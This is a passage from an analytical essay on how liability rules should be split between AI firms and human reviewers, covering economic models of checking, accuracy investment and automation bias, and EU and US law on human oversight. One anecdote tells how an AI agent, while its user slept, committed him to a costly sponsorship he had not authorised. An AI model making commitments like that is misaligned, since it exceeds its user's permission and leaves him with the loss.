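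Even with provable findings, the defence can reward bad checking. Suppose surgery harms only 10 percent of patients, so that operating is worthwhile even without the AI. Checking a recommendation to operate is then pointless, because the surgeon will operate whatever she finds. But a check that finds nothing still moves liability to the firm, so checking protects her more when she is less likely to find anything. At an accuracy of 0.5, a surgeon whose checks find only half of hallucinations saves about €360 in expected damages per check, which exceeds the €200 cost, so she checks every time, while one whose checks find 80 percent saves only about €140 and doesn't check. In slides from April 2026, De Chiara and colleagues list excessive checking to shift liability among the rule's drawbacks.

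### Who pays for a more accurate AI

So far the AI's accuracy has been held fixed. But the firm can raise it by buying better data or testing more, and the surgeon cannot see how much it has spent. If she is liable, the firm spends nothing, because a buyer will not pay extra for care she can't see, as in the earlier example.

A liable firm does invest in accuracy, because that reduces the damages it owes. If nobody checks the AI, raising accuracy by 0.1 saves the firm €300 per patient. The same improvement is worth €440 in total, because the surgeon also performs more successful operations. The firm ignores this extra benefit because it cannot charge for it, so it still invests too little.

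De Chiara and colleagues assume for their graph that raising accuracy from a baseline a₀ to a costs 5[(a − a₀)(1 + a₀)]² per decision, again taken here in thousands of euros. The results below are per 1,000 patients, with a baseline of 0.5 and the firm's spending subtracted.

| Rule | Accuracy the firm chooses | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon liable, accuracy hidden | 0.50 | €1.12m |
| AI firm liable | 0.63 | €0.99m |
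| Defence, findings provable | 0.53 | €1.19m |
| Defence, only the check provable | 0.63 | €0.86m |
| Surgeon liable, accuracy public | 0.64 | €1.33m |

The defence with provable findings is better than simple user liability, because the surgeon checks just as carefully and the firm invests a little. The defence that requires only proof of a check is never better than plain firm liability. Up to an accuracy of 0.95, it leads to the same investment and operations but adds the cost of pointless checks. Above 0.95, the surgeon stops checking, and the firm escapes liability and stops investing.

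Making accuracy public gives the best result in the table. User liability alone then leads to the right investment as well as the right checks, as in Hay and Spier's model. In this example, publishing accuracy adds €210,000 to the result under simple user liability, while the best version of the defence adds only about €70,000. Publishing accuracy also doesn't require a court to find out what the surgeon saw.

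If accuracy stays hidden, the ranking depends on how good the technology is. De Chiara and colleagues prove that firm liability is always better than user liability once the baseline is high enough, and that this point comes at a lower baseline than the one at which the user would stop checking. When the AI is already good, checks add little, but a liable firm will still improve it. With the numbers above, firm liability becomes better than user liability at a baseline of about 0.65, and better than the defence with provable findings at about 0.71. As AI improves, the law may need to move liability from users to AI firms.

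"Better" here means a higher total, though, and a higher total can come with many more injuries. At a baseline of 0.7, firm liability gives a net value of €1.78 million and user liability €1.74 million, but 29 patients are harmed under firm liability and 9 under user liability. Firm liability has the higher total because the surgeon saves the cost of checking and cancels fewer good operations, and because the model assumes that a payment of €20,000 fully makes up for an injury. Anyone who doubts that money can fully make up for a botched operation should want user liability, with its checks, to last longer than the model implies.

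AI firms can also take on liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sue them over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to adopt the system and commit the firm to improving it, since the firm will pay if it doesn't. Other AI firms tell users to verify the output, which may shift some responsibility to the users.

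### Better checkers, worse systems

If the user checks, a liable firm has less reason to improve its system, because the user will catch many of the errors before they cost the firm anything. Without checks, raising accuracy by 0.1 saves the firm €300 per patient. The same improvement saves €60 with a surgeon who catches 80 percent of hallucinations, and only €30 with one who catches 90 percent.

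Some of this is sensible, since there is little point in paying twice to prevent the same error. But the firm considers only its own costs, not what the surgeon spends on checks or the good operations she cancels. De Chiara and colleagues show that making the user better at checking can therefore lead the firm to choose a less accurate system that needs checking over a more accurate one that doesn't, even when the more accurate one would be better overall.

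This result requires a user who checks even though the firm is liable, so it does not apply to the surgeon with only €4,000 of reputation at stake, but it could apply to one who stood to lose €20,000. For mandates, this implies that training overseers better may reduce harm by less than their improved catch rate suggests, because the firm may respond by spending less.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a similar problem, using a model of a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's system for a particular use. In this model, weak safety rules that bind only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules would, while suitable standards for both parties can improve safety and performance together.

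### Partial compensation, bargaining and employees

In the model, a liable user pays for all the harm she causes. Suppose instead that some victims never sue, so the surgeon expects to pay only a fraction of H. With these numbers, if that fraction is below about 51 percent, she never checks, whatever the AI's accuracy. At 60 percent, she checks only up to an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.89 when she pays for all the harm.

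*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of many organisations that use AI agents. Each organisation bears only part of the harm its agents cause, so it puts too little effort into verification. Its share of the harm falls towards zero when enforcement is lax or when harm is spread out and slow to appear.

The claim that user liability works perfectly when accuracy is public also rests on the strong assumption that the AI firm is a monopolist that can charge each user the full value of the system. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that must instead bargain over fees. It sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots, and only the businesses bear the cost of accidents. Because the provider invests in safety before negotiating fees, it gets back only part of what its investment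 is worth and may invest too little.

This weakens the case for relying on public accuracy, but perhaps not by much. If the surgeon's AI firm could keep only half the value of its system, it would raise accuracy to 0.57 instead of 0.64, and the net value would be €1.28 million. That is still more than any rule in the table achieves when accuracy is hidden. A provider with many customers also has more reason to invest, because one improvement benefits all of them and the provider can charge each a fee.

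Tsoy is also more optimistic about how the two sides respond to each other. When the provider invests more in safety, the businesses invest less, but overall safety never falls. Minimum safety standards don't backfire either, whether they apply to the provider or to the businesses. The surgeon's case differs because she either checks or doesn't, so harm can jump when she stops, whereas Tsoy's businesses can cut back their safety training gradually. Like Shavell, Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce a safety level perfectly.

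Neither model includes competing AI firms. De Chiara and colleagues leave open whether competition would encourage investment in accuracy.

Finally, the surgeon in the model both decides whether to check the AI and bears the consequences, while in most organisations different people do each. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models a platform that decides how many doctors to employ and what share of the loss from an error they must bear. The doctors can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes, with 90 percent accuracy, or make their own in ten minutes, with 95 percent accuracy. An error costs €2,000, if Xiao's units are euros.

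The doctors make their own diagnoses only if they bear more than 60 percent of the loss. The platform sets their share at 40 percent, so they confirm the AI's answers. It pays the other 60 percent of each loss, but raising the doctors' share would bring legal and administrative costs and make them harder to retain. With 50 patients an hour, independent diagnosis would prevent 2.5 errors, worth €5,000, and would require at least four more doctors, costing €800 in total. Even allowing for longer waits and the doctors' extra effort, that looks worthwhile for patients. Xiao chose the numbers partly to make both ways of working appear in the results, so they are not evidence about real platforms. The example does show that an organisation can bear most of the liability and still prefer that its staff not check the AI.

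Whether a user checks the AI can also depend on what her peers do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can see whether their peers verify AI output. Checking collapsed when unverified use was visible, even if checks were made easier, but nearly everyone checked when verification was highly visible. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, by contrast, easier checks always widen the range of conditions under which a liable user checks, because she considers only her own costs and correctly judges the AI's accuracy. The second assumption fails for many real users, who trust the AI more than they should.

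## How overtrust and inattention change the best split of liability

De Chiara and colleagues' model leaves out automation bias, which persists with new AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But people may also follow the AI without being biased. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a rational person who accepts the AI's answer even when her own would more likely be right, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. A larger penalty for errors would make her think harder. Bias is harder to correct, because a user who underestimates the chance of an error also underestimates her chance of paying the penalty.

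### Users who overrate the AI

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies this kind of user. In one example, a doctor uses an AI that predicts whether a patient has cancer. Intensive treatment helps some cancer patients and harms anyone who doesn't have cancer. The doctor can't test the prediction, but with effort she may learn whether this patient would benefit from treatment if he did have cancer. If he wouldn't, she doesn't treat him, so a false alarm does no harm.

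Let ε be the AI's error rate, c the harm from treating a healthy patient, and v the share of cancer patients whom treatment would help. After a positive prediction, finding out for certain whether treatment would help prevents an average loss of (1 − v)εc. A doctor who bears a share α of the losses and believes the error rate is ε̃ values this information at only α(1 − v)ε̃c.

If the user estimates the error rate correctly, holding her fully liable leads both her and the AI firm to make the right choices, for the same reason as in Hay and Spier's model.

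If the user overrates the AI, she makes too little effort. The firm, a monopolist in this model, also invests the wrong amount in accuracy, because it can charge only for the accuracy she perceives. It invests too much if perceived accuracy rises faster than true accuracy, and too little if it rises more slowly. Underinvestment seems more likely for good systems. If she thinks a system that is right 90 percent of the time is right 95 percent of the time, the firm could still add ten points of true accuracy but at most five points of perceived accuracy.

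Suppose half of patients have cancer and treatment would help half of those. Treating a healthy patient costs €20,000, and missing a cancer patient costs €4,000 on average. The doctor believes the error rate is half the true rate. Effort worth €250 gives her a 50 percent chance of learning whether treatment would help, and effort worth €1,000 lets her learn this for certain. Achieving an error rate of 10 percent costs the firm €1,000 per prediction, and achieving 5 percent costs €2,000. These illustrative numbers give the following results per prediction.

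| Doctor's beliefs | Who pays for errors | Error rate | Chance she learns whether treatment helps | Expected harm from wrong treatment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Doctor | 10.3% | 52% | €765 | €2,074 |
| Overrates AI | Doctor | 14.0% | 35% | €1,153 | €2,209 |
| Overrates AI | Half each | 11.1% | 14% | €1,032 | €2,165 |
| Overrates AI | AI firm | 9.1% | 0% | €913 | €2,191 |

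Splitting liability recovers about a third of the value lost to the bias. All of the gain comes from a better AI, since the doctor's effort falls by more than half. If the aim were only to reduce harm, the firm should bear all of the liability, even though the doctor would then make no effort.

Firm liability can also increase the user's effort, but only under narrow conditions. Her effort depends on her share of the losses multiplied by the error rate she perceives. If the firm takes on a tenth of her losses, she will try harder only if the AI gets bad enough to raise that perceived rate by more than a ninth, for example from 7 to 7.8 percent.

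Obidzinski and Oytana show that making the firm share the losses can be an improvement when perceived accuracy rises faster than true accuracy. In that case the firm overinvests in accuracy, and sharing the losses makes it cut back. If it cuts back enough, the user becomes more watchful even though she bears less of the loss. When perceived accuracy rises more slowly than true accuracy, firm liability can raise or lower true accuracy, and if accuracy rises, the user's effort certainly falls.

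An oversight mandate that makes the user fully liable gives her more to lose but doesn't correct her beliefs. Article 14's provision on automation bias is meant to correct them, but it relies on the AI firm to do so, and a monopolist profits from the bias. In the table's second row, the doctor expects to lose €716 per prediction when the true figure is €1,432, and the firm can charge her as if the lower figure were right. Obidzinski and Oytana note that a monopolist has no reason to educate its customers, although a competitor might want to correct customers' views of a rival's product.

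Some users have the opposite bias and underrate the AI. Under full user liability, they make too much effort.

### Inattentive users of partly autonomous systems

A driver supervising a partly autonomous car may know how good the car is and still be slow to take over. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, assume that attention fades as the system handles more situations by itself. In one example, each intervention costs the user 40 in effort.

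| Autonomy | Chance the user must intervene | Harm per intervention | Development cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

Harm per intervention triples between the first row and the last, but interventions become so rare that high autonomy is still best.

Naive users ignore the harm their own lapses will cause and value the system only for the work it saves, so they will pay up to 16 for low autonomy and 32 for high autonomy. Sophisticated users know their attention will fade.

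If users bear all the harm, the firm sells the low-autonomy system to everyone at 14 and earns 9. The high-autonomy system would earn only 7, because naive users won't pay for the harm it prevents.

If the firm bears the harm instead, the outcome depends on how many users are naive. When 60 percent are naive, the firm sells the high-autonomy system to everyone, and the total cost falls from 41 to 39. When 25 percent are naive, as in the paper, the firm earns the most by selling the low-autonomy system at 26, which only sophisticated users will pay. Naive users buy neither system, and the total cost rises to 44.5. Obidzinski and Oytana expect the firm to sell the high-autonomy system at a high price in this case, but that would earn it 2, compared with 5.5 for the low-autonomy system.

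They find that, in general, holding the firm liable encourages it to invest in autonomy if it sells to everyone, but may lead it to raise its price or abandon the product. They count slower adoption as a loss because they assume that the AI outperforms its users and that harm occurs only when a person intervenes. If a system is more dangerous than the people it replaces, slower adoption is an advantage.

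In this version of the model, a duty to watch changes who pays without making anyone more attentive, because attention depends only on the system's autonomy. Obidzinski and Oytana also consider users who all know their limits and can improve their attention at a cost. Full user liability is then optimal, although it increases attention less when the system is more autonomous. A mandate for users to watch the system therefore makes most sense when they know the limits of their attention and can improve it.

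### Accidents in which nobody was negligent

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. A negligent operator pays for the accident, but if neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if the product had no defect. This is essentially the "firm liability with a defence" from the first worked example.

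The result depends on Guerra and colleagues' assumption that a court can tell whether the operator was careful but not whether the manufacturer spent enough on research. The manufacturer still invests the right amount because it pays for every accident that careful operators fail to prevent. Buyers don't need to judge safety for themselves because, in a competitive market, manufacturers of dangerous robots have to charge more to cover the damages they pay.

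Their examples of operator negligence include using a medical robot on the wrong patient, skipping maintenance and ignoring alerts, all of which records can show. When applied to a reviewer's judgment, the rule has the same weakness as any defence that rests on a signature, because a record of approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer considered the case.

The rule also gives the manufacturer a reason to record what operators do, because proof that an operator was negligent frees it from paying. Guerra and colleagues welcome this, since manufacturers are better placed than victims to document a lapse. But a firm might design its system to send more alerts than anyone could follow, then blame the reviewer for those she missed. A mandate that makes users responsible for alerts should also limit how many the firm can send.

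*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* finds that when the AI acts as the doctor, making the AI side pay for its faults works well if the medical record can be used to distinguish the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease. If the record is too coarse for that, there may be no liability rule that achieves the best outcome.

A careful operator pays no damages, so she may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge for each use to cover the risk that use adds.

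The other problem arises when the operator cannot pay for the harm. Suppose the user in the example has only €5. Checking costs €1 and saves her at most €0.50, so she doesn't check. That makes her negligent, so the firm owes nothing and doesn't test. The total cost is €10. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the firm would still test, and the total would be €6.50. Victims would also receive full compensation instead of €5.

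### Making the firm pay more than the harm

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) studies semi-autonomous products that can cause both ordinary accidents and disasters too large for full liability to be practical. It finds that making the firm liable for more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can prevent excessive autonomy and improve welfare, even if it reduces research.

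An example shows why this might work. Suppose each task that a system takes over from people adds €10 in expected ordinary losses (a 1 in 1,000 chance of €10,000) and €10 in expected disaster losses (a 1 in 10 million chance of €100 million). If the firm has only €20 million, it can't pay more than that for a disaster, so its expected disaster cost is €2 per task. It therefore bears only €12 of the €20 expected loss and automates too much. If courts charged it €18,000 for each ordinary loss of €10,000, it would bear the full €20.

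This corrects the total risk but not its parts. Research that halves both risks saves the firm €10, the same amount it saves society. But research that eliminates only the disaster risk is worth €10 to society and only €2 to the firm. Chen and Hua similarly find that liability can produce efficient "balanced" research but not efficient research aimed at extreme risks. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

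A mandate could be such a regulation, but only if the overseer can stop a disaster. If it moves ordinary liability from the firm to the user, it may remove the financial restraint on autonomy, especially when buyers don't demand a lower price. Hua (2024), presenting the model at a seminar, also reported that the best level of liability differs between the AI and its human user even when they cause identical losses. The harm from a single accident is therefore not enough to decide how much each should pay.

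Obidzinski and Oytana worry about too little autonomy, unlike Chen and Hua, who worry about too much, because the AI itself never causes harm in Obidzinski and Oytana's model. In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li (2025) study robots that can run autonomously or under human control. They find that the effect of liability rules on autonomy depends on the size of the market, and that extensive strict liability is never the best rule.

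### Care by both sides in medicine

*Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) models harm that depends on care by both the AI producer and the physician. In this model, it is efficient either to hold the producer strictly liable and the physician liable only when at fault, or to hold the physician alone fully liable.

The fault-based rule works only if courts can recognise careless medicine, and full physician liability presumably works only if physicians can pay damages and judge the risk correctly. Neither rule is a safe basis for a mandate if physicians overrate the AI and there is no record of whether they were paying attention.

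In Chopard and Musy's 2024 working paper, the result depends on how the producer and physician share the compensation and on whether their care is complementary. In the worked examples so far, it is not. Care is complementary if, for instance, a clearer display makes a doctor's check more effective. It then makes sense to require both at once, as Articles 14 and 26 do.

Chopard and Musy link the combination of strict and fault-based liability to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission withdrew that proposal in February 2025, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

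### Who should pay

The table summarizes these results. For biased users, "visible" accuracy means they can see when the AI improves, even though they overrate it.

| Accuracy | Users | Can users pay? | Who should bear liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Attentive | Yes | The user |
| Visible | Attentive | No | The user as far as possible, and the firm for the rest |
| Visible | Biased | Yes | Often both, if a better AI outweighs the user's lost effort |
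| Visible | Biased | No | Mostly the firm |
| Hidden | Attentive | Yes | The firm unless the user was careless, if courts can judge the user's care; the user unless the firm was careless, if they can judge only the firm's; otherwise the user for weak AI and the firm for strong AI |
| Hidden | Attentive | No | The firm, unless the user can pay for most of the harm |
| Hidden | Biased | Yes | The firm, except for lapses by the user that a court can prove |
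| Hidden | Biased | No | The firm |

None of these models combines user bias with either an inability to pay or hidden accuracy, so the recommendations for those cases are inferences. They seem reasonable, since a user who underestimates the risk and has little to lose will respond weakly to liability.

Market power makes some of the other rows less certain. The rule for attentive users who cannot pay comes from Hay and Spier's model, which assumes a competitive market. *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers* (Friehe, Rössler and Schulte, 2023) finds that a monopolist's safety choices are distorted both when only the user is liable and when the firm pays the damages the user cannot.

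The best split of liability can also change as the AI improves, and not always in the same direction. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen, 2026) finds that the best level of physician liability either falls steadily as the AI's accuracy rises or first rises and then falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is. A legislature that reduces physicians' liability whenever the AI improves could therefore do so too early.

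## How a human reviewer moves legal responsibility

In practice, the split of liability often depends on whether a person looked at the AI's output before anyone acted on it, although the models in the previous sections treat the split as something legislators choose. A reviewer's involvement can put a system outside a regulation's scope, help a user prove that it was careful, or make the reviewer the legal cause of the harm. AI firms can also make review a contractual duty.

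### Exemptions for decisions that involve a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

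As Green warned, a nominal reviewer can be enough to avoid these duties. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (*Humanwashing*, 2026) think that the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside these protections, and that the public may learn very little about those that involve a human.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to someone else. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this argument, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender could not explain it without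 knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (National Law Review). The ruling relied on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

This is a much better test than whether an employee was present, because it depends on what lenders do with the scores. A lender that rejects 98 of every 100 low scorers presumably draws strongly on the score, while one that rejects 60 may not. But an applicant would struggle to prove either figure, because the lender has the records. The European Commission later proposed restructuring Article 22, but a draft compromise among national governments dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

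The AI Act has a separate exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed sensitive fields escapes the high-risk rules, including the oversight duties, if it does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review";
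- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is never exempt from high-risk classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI firm also cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" could not. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case could not be exempt either, even if an official makes the final decision. Where human review matters, the Commission expects it to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and to cover the evidence behind the original decision as well as the AI's result.

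This is probably the clearest attempt in any of these rules to stop a firm from escaping them by adding a nominal reviewer. However, the guidelines are a draft, and the AI firm assesses its own system. The assessment is also based on what the firm intends the system to do, so if caseworkers start to treat a "preparatory" summary as a verdict, the original classification may not reflect that change.

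Another exemption in the Act already applies. Since August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have had to label it unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*. A careless review can satisfy the first condition, but the second makes somebody answerable for the text.

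American medical device law also exempts some software that leaves the decision to a professional. Under a 2016 amendment, software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinicians can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Makers of software that qualifies avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

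The condition concerns what the clinician is able to do, much like Article 14 of the AI Act. In 2022 guidance that it has since revised, the FDA recognised that ability may not be enough. It warned of automation bias and excluded software for urgent decisions, because a hurried clinician has no time to review the reasons.

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers decide whether they are exempt. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions based on other factors. An employer that considers the score only one of several factors, and not a decisive one, does not have to publish an audit.

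For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits, or about 5 percent, and 13 of the notices that the law requires. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, relied on human discretion to escape it, or did not use such tools at all. New York State's comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement was also weak. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while state auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

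### Review as proof of care

A user covered by a liability rule may still avoid liability by showing that it supervised the AI properly. Under section 831 of Germany's Civil Code, for example, an employer owes damages for harm that its workers unlawfully cause on the job, unless it took reasonable care in selecting them and, where necessary, in directing their work. An employer could try to meet this standard by showing that it hired a qualified reviewer and trained her. Article 26 of the AI Act requires users to do much the same, so the paperwork for complying with it could also serve as evidence under section 831.

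German courts have limited this defence by holding companies responsible for organising their work safely. The defence also does not apply to claims under a contract. A hospital that gives a well-qualified reviewer an impossible caseload could therefore still be held liable.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a company avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing. A company that discovers the violation through an internal review is also protected if it substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework, such as one from the US standards agency NIST. NIST's main framework calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. The Texas law also protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so it does not determine what victims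 can recover in ordinary lawsuits.

Courts may mistake the mere presence of a reviewer for due care. If they do, and the AI firm pays unless the user was careless, the user in the cost example will assign a reviewer who signs without reading. If she costs €0.20 per use and does not reduce risk, she raises the total cost from €6.50 with no reviewer to €6.70. The total is €5.50 if the user really checks.

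Evidence of oversight can also hurt the user. A log showing that reviewers spent three seconds on each file is good evidence of negligence. The power to supervise can itself create liability. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that American copyright law can make one party liable for another's infringement if it had the "right and ability to supervise" the activity. The paper raises the worry that people who use autonomous systems will escape liability because they lack this ability. A user whose staff can stop or override the system would find that argument harder to make.

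### When the reviewer becomes the cause

An AI firm may accept that its system was faulty and still argue that the reviewer caused the harm by approving the output. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a party whose negligence threatens harm normally remains liable when another person fails to prevent it. But the party is not liable if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to that other person "because of lapse of time or otherwise".

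An AI firm could argue that an oversight mandate shifts the duty in this way. The argument looks weak under the AI Act, which gives the firm its own design duties, and stronger under a law that places duties only on the user.

Drug makers already benefit from a similar rule. Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug generally satisfies its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The rule makes sense when the doctor can weigh a listed side effect against what she knows about the patient, but much less sense for an AI error she cannot detect.

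*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses AB 316, a California law that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by arguing that it acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. A company that can't use the autonomy defense may therefore have more reason to blame the person who approved the system's output.

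One of Yao's cases shows how much a single approval could matter. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay the fee, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao considers it crucial whether the agent asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship. If he had pressed "confirm" on a long list of proposed actions, even without reading it, he would have found it much harder to disown the deal.

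The need to prove causation can also protect a user that does not check. In the cost example, if the firm has tested its system, the user's check lowers the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 2 percent, so it would prevent only half of the accidents that happen without one. A victim usually has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so she would narrowly fail, and the user could skip every check without paying damages. The victim's case gets harder to prove as the share of accidents that checks prevent falls.

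Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts have already dealt with such problems in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. Some courts award damages for the lost chance in those cases. Under this rule, a user in the example that skipped the check would pay €50 after each accident, or €2 per use on average. That exceeds the €1 cost of checking, so the user would check.

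The worst result comes when the reviewer's approval shifts liability from the AI firm to someone who cannot pay. Suppose the user hires an outside contractor with no assets to sign off on every output, and courts hold only the contractor responsible. The contractor signs without reading, and the firm stops testing because buyers cannot see whether it tests.

| What the parties do | Chance of accident | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost |
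|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm tests, user checks | 2% | €3.50 | €2 | €5.50 |
| Firm tests, reviewer only signs | 4% | €2.70 | €4 | €6.70 |
| Firm does not test, reviewer only signs | 10% | €0.20 | €10 | €10.20 |

In the last row, the reviewer makes things worse than if nobody took any care at all, which would cost €10.

### Contracts

AI firms commonly tell their customers to check the output. In its December 2024 terms of use for individuals outside Europe, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate", before using or sharing it. The terms also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the past year. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review output before it became final in certain high-risk uses, such as legal and medical advice to consumers. JPMorgan also leaves losses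 from an AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

These terms do not bind a third party whom the system harms. They mainly decide whether the firm or the user bears the loss in the end, so they are less dangerous than a rule that frees the firm from all liability.

If the firm must pay victims but can recover the money from the user, the result resembles Hay and Spier's residual liability. In the cost example, if the user has only €10, the firm bears the remaining €90, so it still tests, and the victim is fully compensated.

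In some contracts, the vendor indemnifies the customer. Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims requires them to keep its content filters on and not to infringe deliberately. It is fairly easy to establish whether a customer has turned off a filter, but not whether an employee read an output carefully. Microsoft also influences the risk of infringement through its choice of models and filters. The promise doesn't cover misdiagnoses or wrongful arrests, where the customer's checking matters more.

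### The two EU liability directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive limits how far an AI firm can reduce its liability by relying on a human reviewer. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a defective system misreads a scan and the hospital's reviewer misses the mistake, the AI firm still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of this from the hospital. The firm also cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

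Under the directive, an oversight mandate could even make it easier to hold the AI firm liable. Courts must presume a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the high-risk rules apply, a patient might therefore use a breach of Article 14 to prove her case.

However, the directive has some large gaps. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data but not, as ActuIA notes, purely financial loss, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan. A court can also reduce compensation if the victim was at fault, which matters when the overseer is the victim, as can happen in a partly autonomous car.

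The victim still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an AI firm might argue that people are entitled to expect safety only from the system and a competent reviewer together, not from the system alone. If courts accept this, having a reviewer will protect the firm from liability. Courts could reasonably reject the argument when the firm knows that reviewers rarely catch the error in question.

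EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Austria had not finished, according to DLA Piper.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims against AI firms and users. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, and DLA Piper attributes the failure largely to differences between national legal systems. Victims therefore have to rely on national law for losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

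But the proposal would have done little for victims of decisions that a person had reviewed, because it excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person then made an assessment and acted on it. The drafters reasoned that victims could trace such harm to a human act without special help. That reasoning is fair if the victim only needs somebody to sue, but the exclusion directs her towards the reviewer even when the AI firm could have prevented the error more easily. Wilson and colleagues argue that the exclusion encouraged companies to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

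The directive may return in some form. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over reviving AI liability rules. Brando Benifei, a centre-left member, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a renewed European approach in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). A revived directive with the same exclusion would again reward nominal oversight.

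### The person who takes the blame

Besides changing other people's liability, the reviewer can take the blame herself. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people assign responsibility for an accident to a human who had little control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it.

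One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. They then reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but later investigators also found serious faults in the plant's control room, training and management. A light connected to the valve's actual position would have shown that it was open, though better operators might have worked this out without one.

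Legislators can make this problem worse by requiring a human without deciding what she is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that such a person can have:

- correcting errors, including bias and failures to fit an unusual case;
- providing resilience, by taking over or stopping the system when it fails;
- justifying decisions with reasons;
- protecting the dignity of those affected;
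- holding responsibility, so that there is someone to blame or sue;
- standing in for other people or for human values, or as proof that somebody did something;
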